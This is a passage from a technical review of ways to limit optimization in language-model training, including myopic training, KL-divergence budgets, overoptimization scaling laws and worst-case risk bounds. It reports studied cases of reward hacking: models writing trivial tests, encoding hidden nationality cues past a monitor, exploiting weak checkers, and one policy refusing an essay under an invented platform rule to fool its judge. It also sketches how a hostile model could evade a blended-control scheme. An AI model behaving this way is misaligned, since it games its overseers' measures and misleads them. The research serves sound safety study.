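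Suppose the developers know that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, it is moving at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true reward. True reward is certain to rise as long as this sum is below 90 degrees, which means cos φ > sin θ. The developers can observe cos φ, because it is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance divided by the highest possible rate of gain. They should therefore stop when

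$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\times(\text{highest possible rate})$$

Training stops when the rate falls below 50 percent of its maximum for θ = 30 degrees, or below 87 percent for θ = 60 degrees.

The rule prevented every decline in true reward in Karwowski and colleagues' simulated environments, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic by design, stopping training as soon as any candidate for the true reward would fall, even though most others would still rise. If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

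The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. Developers would have to estimate the frequencies from samples, which takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results, and they would need an independent judgement of true quality to estimate θ. The rule also suggests a weakness in any fixed cap on distance, because the right place to stop depends on how much reward each further unit of distance adds.

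### Myopic training

Karwowski and colleagues also found that declines were less severe when they trained agents to be short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on short-sightedness. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce a first step that is useful only for cheating later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits an action only with its immediate reward and an approval score, an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The model can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

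In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on those tests, even though both methods used the same rewards. The setting was artificial, since Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

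In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, but it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and then decided accordingly. Changing the nationality made no difference to the MONA model's decisions.

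The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent could score twice by first pushing a box in front of a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that an agent trained the ordinary way cheated 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and perfect approval scores, the agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. With a learned approval model instead, Heath's best run also showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence either way, because an agent that rarely finishes anything has little chance to cheat, and Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

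The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden nationality cues came back.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA creates no incentive for a model to use its actions to influence later states or rewards. The trained model might still cheat over several steps, either by luck or because of a tendency it learned elsewhere. It could also cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that checks for the expected test cases and returns stored answers.

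They also reject KL divergence as a safety measure, arguing that distance from the initial model has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise, and that developers who can't see the cheating can't easily choose the right limit. Both objections apply to a divergence budget. A cap on the worst-case ratio partly addresses the first, because it limits the danger relative to the reference model's own rate of harm.

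### The cost in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers would not be worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly and so would greatly reduce performance. It describes myopic training with approval as more promising. No measurements support the predicted loss of performance, and the paper notes that most methods in this family have not been tested on frontier systems.

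MONA's programming experiment is the best reply. The limited model scored lower on the measured reward but did the task better, so some of the performance that a limit appears to lose may have been cheating. But this reply works only where the reward is badly flawed, because limiting optimization of a sound reward simply loses performance. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would struggle to find something like AlphaGo's "Move 37" in Go, which baffled expert players until they saw how good it was, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. The losses of 10 to 44 percent under geometric early stopping also support DeepMind, especially as about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments had no decline to prevent.

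The objection is weaker against a limit that varies by task. A divergence budget could allow more movement in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, than in open-ended conversation, where the score comes from a reward model.

### Limits on choices and limits on training

Satisficers, quantilizers and aspiration-based agents apply their limit each time they choose an action. Early stopping and myopic training limit the process that produces the system, as a budget across training runs would. An impact penalty limits the choice of actions if the system plans with it, but limits the training process if developers only subtract it from the training reward.

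| Proposal | What it limits | Where it acts | What an outsider would need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Nothing above the threshold | Choices | The threshold and the order in which the system considers plans |
| Aspirations | Expected total of a metric | Choices | The target, the world model and results from many runs |
| Attainable utility preservation | Change in ability to achieve auxiliary goals | Either | The auxiliary goals and a way to estimate attainable values |
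| Geometric early stopping | Training after the proxy's rate of gain drops | Training | Saved checkpoints, proxy rewards and evidence for θ |
| Myopic training | How many later steps count toward an action's reward | Training | The training code and the source of the approval scores |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes limited optimization as a constraint applied while the system runs, so its conclusions about satisficers and quantilizers don't establish the drawbacks of a limit on training.

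The guarantees for satisficers, quantilizers and aspiration-based agents assume that the system chooses by the stated rule, but a trained network chooses by whatever procedure training produced. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) warns that if this procedure is itself an optimizer, safety properties of the training objective may not transfer to it. Even a short training run could result in a model that plans very hard, particularly if the reference model already did.

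A guarantee can still apply to a finished model if someone checks that the model meets the guarantee's conditions. For example, the quantilizer's bound holds for any model that keeps the probability of every output under the 1/q ceiling, however the developers trained it.

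## How true quality rises and falls with distance from the reference

Karwowski and colleagues' rule for early stopping requires a developer to know how far the proxy can point away from the true reward, and nobody knows this for a language model. Researchers have instead moved language models to many distances from the reference model, measured quality at each distance, and looked for the peak. If the peak came at the same distance in every training run, a developer could use that distance as the budget.

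### The 2022 experiments

Having people judge answers from every stage of training would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts) as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

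The proxy score kept rising with distance, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the initial model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, since KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The coefficients a and b differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise.

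Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying out several, so the formulas should be judged by how well they predict new data. They chose the best-of-n formula using results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they went up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula as strictly, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

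The curves are averages over many questions, and single questions can look quite different. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top-scoring answer was a muddled one about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which got a higher gold score than the sponge.

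### Where the peak lies

Quality peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak and its height are

$$d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad R^*=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\,a/b-1},\qquad R^*=b\,e^{\,a/b-1}$$

Suppose best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.2, with gold scores measured in standard deviations. The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which is reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain there is 1.25 standard deviations. If reinforcement learning has a = 1 and b = 0.4, its peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and the gain is 1.8 standard deviations.

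Whatever the coefficients, the share of the best possible gain that a model keeps depends only on how its KL divergence compares with the divergence at the peak:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

A cap is better set too low than too high. Stopping at half the ideal divergence loses 5 to 9 percent of the gain, while going to twice the ideal loses 8 to 17 percent. Long runs overshoot easily, because KL divergence in the reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training for twice the ideal number of steps would therefore roughly quadruple the divergence and lose 39 percent of the gain.

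Locating the peak is much harder. In the reinforcement learning example, lowering b from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41, so a modest error in estimating b would misplace the cap by a factor of two. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, for best-of-n and some related methods, true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. It also gives an algorithm for finding the right amount of selection, but the algorithm needs a sample of answers with their true rewards.

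### What moves the peak

Better proxies moved the peak farther from the reference. As the proxy reward models got larger, b fell smoothly, while a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it.

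The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but gold scores for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are not much evidence, but if the pattern holds, a regulator would not have to change a cap each time models grew.

Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at any given distance without raising the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. Lambert's *Over Optimization* instead states that a higher penalty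 reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might depend heavily on training settings, which may explain the disagreement. Some developers have dropped the penalty, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) names GLM-4.5 and Olmo as earlier examples.

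The curve can change with the method used to restrain training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that lowers the estimated value of outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and leaves other outputs alone. Models trained this way could move further from the reference before quality fell than models trained with a KL penalty. A fixed cap in nats would hold a developer to the same distance with either method.

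The training method matters most. Best-of-n uses little KL divergence because it only chooses among answers the initial model gives. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the last update produced, so the changes accumulate, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score. In the example above, a cap of 20 nats would suit reinforcement learning but would never stop best-of-n, which would need more than a billion draws per answer to reach it.

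Comparing methods by KL divergence does seem to work for forgetting, the loss of earlier skills that often follows fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a fine-tuned model forgets. In a small image-recognition network, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning followed the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence. So a single cap for all methods might be a reasonable safeguard against forgetting, even though it is a poor one against overoptimization.

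### Training directly on preferences

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of answers. These direct alignment methods raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measure both changes against the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarizing Reddit posts. They used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 judge how often the policies' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

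The win rate rose and then fell with KL divergence for all three methods, although IPO declined less than the others. When the constraint was loose, models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) likewise found peaks after 30 to 40 percent of the data, and its own variant improved more per nat of KL divergence.

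A model can overoptimize even without a separate proxy to exploit, because the training loss depends only on answers that appear in the data. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest when the model gives A and B equal probability, however small that probability is. The model can therefore reach the lowest loss while nearly always giving some answer C, which nobody has ever compared with anything.

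The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show which formula is right, and the two formulas' predictions differ greatly far beyond the peak.

Small policies did worse here. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference under the same constraint and began to overoptimize almost immediately. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, and they found that small reward models are easier to exploit.

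### A budget that grows with the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the right divergence budget depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and lets the policy move at most K nats from the reference. The average gain in true reward, Δ, then satisfies

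$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof is short and deals with K and M separately. The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so its average gain is zero. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under a policy K nats away is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference's average of e^f. Taking f to be the gain multiplied by a positive number t gives

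$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where quality rises in proportion to the square root of KL divergence.

A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The developer has learned nothing about any other answers. The policy can do no better than pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

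Past roughly log(pM) nats, more divergence doesn't reliably improve quality, and Aouad and colleagues recommend that the budget grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, and each additional nat requires 2.7 times as much data. A developer with 100,000 comparisons who wanted 5 more nats would need about 15 million comparisons.

This is the most direct rule so far for setting a divergence budget, but it is more useful for deciding how a budget should grow than how large it should be. With M = 100,000 and p = 0.01, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6 nats. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some datasets allow a gain of the same form, up to a constant factor, with log(p√(2M)) as the limit from data. That limit is only 1.5 nats here, and it grows by 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data. The theory therefore leaves a wide range of possible budgets even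 if p, a stylized measure of how much the relevant answers to different prompts overlap, is known.

The theorem also doesn't show that exceeding the budget does harm. In the part of the proof that constructs a good policy, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. A policy that scores higher on that estimate is better on average, so extra divergence is useless rather than harmful. Quality falls when the proxy is worse than the best estimate the data allow, as trained reward models are, and the theorem doesn't cover how much worse they are. It also assumes that rewards are normally distributed, which excludes the rare, extreme errors that can make even a small divergence dangerous.

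Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They also tried reweighting the answers as an ideal KL-penalized policy would. The theory predicts that the peak gain is linear in √(log M), and a straight line explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. It still explained about 95 to 96 percent when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

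These fits are impressive, but they are for the height of the peak. A budget needs the KL divergence at which the peak occurs, and Aouad and colleagues did not fit that. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fit about as well as one in √(log M). Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit could come partly from the variety of prompts. They trained no policies, and because reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than selection, a budget derived from selection might be far too tight for it.

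### Rewards from automatic checkers

Much recent training uses verifiable rewards, where a program accepts or rejects each answer. The proxy matches the truth if this checker is perfect, but some checkers accept wrong answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor, so it does not favor accepted wrong answers over accepted correct ones.

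Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly 30 percent of the time, gets a wrong answer past the checker 10 percent of the time, and fails the check otherwise. Three out of four accepted answers are then correct, and changing the strength of the penalty does not change that share. With almost no penalty, the model is right 75 percent of the time and fools the checker 25 percent of the time. It has then moved ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, from the reference, and its reward can't rise any further. True quality never falls as the penalty weakens.

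Real training can stray far from the ideal path. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) had a small language model replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. Their checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints. Under the ideal policy, about half of the accepted answers would still have been correct. After reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Copying was presumably easier to learn than applying the rules.

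In simpler simulations, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When the share was 10 percent, correctness improved throughout training. At 30 percent it improved and then declined, and at 50 percent it declined from the beginning. With the same checker, the right budget can therefore be large for one reference model and zero for another.

They also proved that a developer can't, in general, tell which case applies from the training record, even if the record includes every answer, probability and parameter. The checker gives the same verdicts whether the answers it accepts are right or wrong, so training looks identical in both cases. A KL divergence calculated from this record has the same limitation. Information from outside the record helped. When the researchers revealed the true correctness of a quarter of the accepted answers and used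 it to correct the training, 95.2 percent of test answers were correct. An auditor of a divergence budget would likewise need both the two models and some independent judgements of the answers.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of checker error. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, and the researchers could calculate exactly which features of the request had determined the decision. One flawed checker tested only whether the listed features were enough to settle the decision, so listing almost everything earned a high score. Over 150 training steps, the score under this checker reached 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact checker, true quality rose to 0.871 on average.

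A checker that looked only at the final decision gave full marks almost immediately, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Errors that mostly preserved the ranking of good and bad explanations did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues could predict the type of outcome before training by combining a short trial run with measures of how often a checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high. They could not reliably predict the size of the damage, because it varied between setups. A laboratory could use such a test to decide which rewards need a tighter budget, but could not yet convert the result into a budget in nats.

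Learned checkers have also failed in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from a fine-tuned checker began to diverge from GPT-4o's judgement after about 450 rounds of training. The policy had learned to get past the checker with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long, meaningless text. A checker based on fixed rules did not have this problem.

### Rubrics and agents

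For open-ended questions, developers may have a model grade each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using either a weak or a strong grader. With the weak grader, scores on HealthBench, an independent medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With the strong grader, scores were still rising at the end of training. The weak grader's errors grew similarly for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which supports Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size matters little.

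The same experiments suggest that KL divergence could also help developers decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues took answers the model wrote when it could see the rubric, and compared the probabilities it gave them with and without the rubric. The difference estimates the per-token KL divergence between the model with the rubric and the model without it. In all four main runs, this estimate was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges found the best quality. The training reward from the weak grader gave no signal to stop. This does not contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, because the model's understanding of the rubric adds information that the grader's verdicts lack. Four runs are too few to rely on, but a developer could easily record this estimate alongside the distance from the reference.

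There is less evidence about agents, meaning models that take many actions with tools. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks with training on tasks that rewarded cheating. It then tests two models on programming problems that they can pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, the first model cheated 0.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and 52 percent after training that rewarded cheating. The second model's rates were 6.4 and 13 percent. Ordinary training also increased lying on a separate honesty test, from about 18 percent to 25 percent in one model and to 23 percent in the other.

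Best-of-n selection can also go wrong in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high as the number of candidates grows. With 75 candidates, choosing randomly among the high-scoring ones, favouring those with higher scores, helped only modestly. By the usual formula, taking the best of 75 moves each choice only about 3.3 nats from the reference, but a robot makes many choices in a row.

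Most of these newer experiments track training steps or rates of cheating, so their results can't be plotted on Gao and colleagues' curves. They confirm that quality can peak and then fall with modern models and rewards, but they don't show whether the peak comes at a predictable number of nats when an agent works through a long task.

### When the gold standard is wrong

Every curve depends on what the researchers count as true quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses a stronger model as its gold judge, notes that a constant bias in that judge would shift its curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the training score rises. A measured decline is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, but a measured rise is weaker evidence that there isn't one, because the judge's errors may grow as training continues.

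Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, saw this happen in a modern version of the 2022 experiment. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and they trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, the gold score fell while the training score was near its maximum. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

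When the smaller judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, the gold score kept rising, slowly for about the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the most successful policy's answers had become useless. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added an assessment praising its refusal. All of the 100 or so outputs the researchers read used the same strategy.

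This is the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues did not expect their own models to show. The policy here had only 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. On a public test of creative writing with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy beat the baseline model about 90 percent of the time.

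Human judgement is an incomplete way to find where true quality peaks. Lambert recounts an experiment in which Bai and co-workers split a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other one. But two reward models that learn from the same kind of labels may make the same mistakes. The choice of standard can also matter a lot. In the rubric experiments, strong judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, while those who didn't use it preferred the original, because the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A developer who used the rubric to look for the peak would have kept training.

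## When a small distance hides a large risk

Curves of quality against distance describe a model's average answer. A safety budget also has to prevent rare disasters, and a cap on average KL divergence is poorly suited to doing so.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose the reference model causes a disaster once in a million outputs, and a developer lets the trained model move up to 4.6 nats away from it. Sort all possible outputs into disastrous and harmless ones. Write p for the reference model's probability of a disaster and x for the trained model's. The way to get from p to x with the least divergence is to multiply the probabilities of all disastrous outputs by one factor and those of all harmless outputs by another. The divergence is then

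$$D=x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}$$

With p at one in a million, D reaches 4.6 nats when x is 0.38. A cap of 4.6 nats therefore permits a model that causes a disaster in 38 percent of its outputs. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses the same 4.6 nats but causes a disaster in at most one in ten thousand outputs.

The dangerous model makes each disastrous output about 380,000 times as likely as before. The logarithm of that factor is only 12.9, and it applies to 38 percent of its outputs. The log-ratio for the rest is about −0.5, so the average log-ratio is 4.6.

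Tightening the cap helps less than one might hope. A cap of one nat still permits a disaster in 9.5 percent of outputs, and a cap of a tenth of a nat permits one in 1.2 percent. A safer reference model helps even less. If it causes a disaster once in a billion outputs instead of once in a million, a cap of 4.6 nats still permits a disaster in 25 percent of outputs. The permitted probability is very roughly the cap divided by ln(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of disaster, and this logarithm grows slowly as p shrinks.

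Under a cap on the worst-case ratio, the permitted risk is proportional to the reference model's own risk, so making the reference model a thousand times safer lowers the limit by the same factor. The two caps therefore can't be made equivalent by choosing a different number of nats.

A finite cap on KL divergence rules out an output entirely only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero. Language models normally give every output some probability, but a developer can create zeros, for example by letting the trained model choose only among the tokens that make up the top 98 percent of the reference model's probability. This removes rare tokens, but a dangerous answer may consist entirely of common ones.

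Researchers working on copyright protection face the same choice between an average and a maximum. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model that never saw a particular work. A cap on the worst-case ratio limits the chance of copying that work just as it limits the chance of a disaster. To get a similar result from average KL divergence, they have to assume that the log-ratio usually stays close to its average, and they add the probability that it doesn't to the bound. In the disaster example, the log-ratio is either 12.9 or −0.5, never near its average of 4.6, so the added probability is 1 and the bound doesn't limit the chance of disaster.

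*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy even the stricter cap and still enable verbatim copying. The cap applies to each response separately, and the permitted factors multiply when someone combines several responses.

### Random drift and deliberate optimization

The 38 percent figure is a worst case, reached only if training puts all of the permitted divergence into making disasters more likely. Random changes would be very unlikely to do this, because they would spread over countless differences in wording that don't matter. An optimizer puts divergence wherever it raises the reward, including into a disaster if one happens to score well. Every trusted model may have some dangerous policy within a modest distance, because the danger can lie in a small part of the policy's behaviour. A budget in average nats may therefore stop random drift without stopping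 an optimizing adversary.

The same objection applies to a related proposal for finished models. A developer would run a powerful model of unknown safety beside a weaker trusted one and blend their token probabilities so that the blend stays within a set divergence of the trusted model. If the powerful model is trying to cause harm, it can stay close to the trusted model on most tokens and use the allowed divergence on the few that matter.

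Very small budgets offer a better trade between gain and risk. The possible gain in true reward grows with the square root of the divergence, as in the bound by Aouad and colleagues, while the permitted probability of a disaster grows roughly in proportion to the divergence itself. Reducing the cap from 10 nats to 0.1 cuts the largest possible gain by a factor of 10 and the permitted probability from 76 percent to 1.2 percent, a factor of about 64. But 1.2 percent is still about 12,000 times the reference model's rate.

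A cap on the ratio is feasible in some settings. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, a record of its actions and the harm they caused, and an optimized but untested new policy. The user chooses a tolerable level of expected harm, and the method uses the record to limit how much more likely the new policy may make any action than the safe policy does. It estimates the harm the new policy would cause by multiplying each recorded harm by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for that action. The method begins with a very strict limit and loosens it for as long as the estimated harm, plus a margin for the finite record, stays within the user's tolerance. When the system runs, it draws candidate actions and rejects some so that the actions it takes follow the limited policy.

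Prinster and colleagues prove that expected harm stays within the stated tolerance, under assumptions about how stable the procedure is. Their method is close to what a safety budget should do, since the user chooses a level of risk and the method calculates the permitted distance. When they used it to design biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that nobody could make. However, the method relies on a record that contains the harm, and a one-in-a-million disaster probably won't be in it.

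### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

Training will favour disasters, or worthless outputs, if the reward contains rare but very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a policy can exploit such errors while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero nats. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and assume that the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity.

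Their first theorem says that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another distribution with an average as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Values of at least t now occur a fraction c/t of the time, so they add at least c to the average. The divergence is about

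$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

where Pr(X > t) is the original probability of exceeding the threshold. As t grows, the factor 1/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence goes to zero.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. If a policy raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent, the average error rises by about 15 and the distance is 0.15 nats. If the policy instead makes the error exceed a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average also rises by about 15, but the distance is only 0.0003 nats. If the reward were normally distributed, a distance of 0.0003 nats could raise its average by only about 0.02 standard deviations.

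In a second theorem, Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility has a light tail, its average can hardly rise at such small divergences. The proxy reward can therefore become enormous while true utility is no higher than the reference model's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although their result shows only a lack of gain and doesn't by itself imply a disaster. But the first theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, so if the reference model's harms have a heavy tail, a policy can raise expected harm without limit while its KL divergence stays near zero. A cap on the worst-case ratio would limit expected harm to a fixed multiple of the reference model's.

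The light-tailed case is more encouraging. If the error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. This result can fail without independence. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers that the proxy overrates, so true utility stays within that range however hard one selects.

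Kwa and colleagues also looked at the tails of the scores from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards and found some, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write them. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would move 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain only 0.026 in reward.

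This is moderately reassuring about those reward models. It also means heavy tails probably don't explain the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, at least if their reward models were similar. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that errors and true quality are not independent, for instance because whatever exploits a reward model also makes answers worse.

A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by putting an upper limit on the reward, but this can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. An upper limit also doesn't solve the two-outcome problem, because if a disaster earns the maximum reward, the agent still scores best by using all the divergence the cap allows to make that disaster more likely.

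### Chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between the average log-ratio and the worst-case ratio. It averages the ratio itself over the trained model's outputs and subtracts 1:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

An output that becomes 380,000 times as likely counts as 12.9 in the KL divergence and as 380,000 here.

This divergence has an exact relation to harm. Let c be any measure of harm, σ its standard deviation over the reference model's outputs, and ρ the correlation, over those same outputs, between an output's harm and the factor by which training made it more likely. Then

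$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[c]=\rho\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The increase in harm depends on how far the model moved and on whether it moved toward harmful outputs. A distance measures only the first. But ρ can't exceed 1, so a cap on the chi-squared divergence limits the increase to σ√χ².

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99, a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a worst-case ratio of 100. Using those three numbers as caps gives very different limits on the probability of a disaster:

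| Reference model's disaster rate | KL divergence at most 4.6 nats | Chi-squared at most 99 | Worst-case ratio at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 38% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
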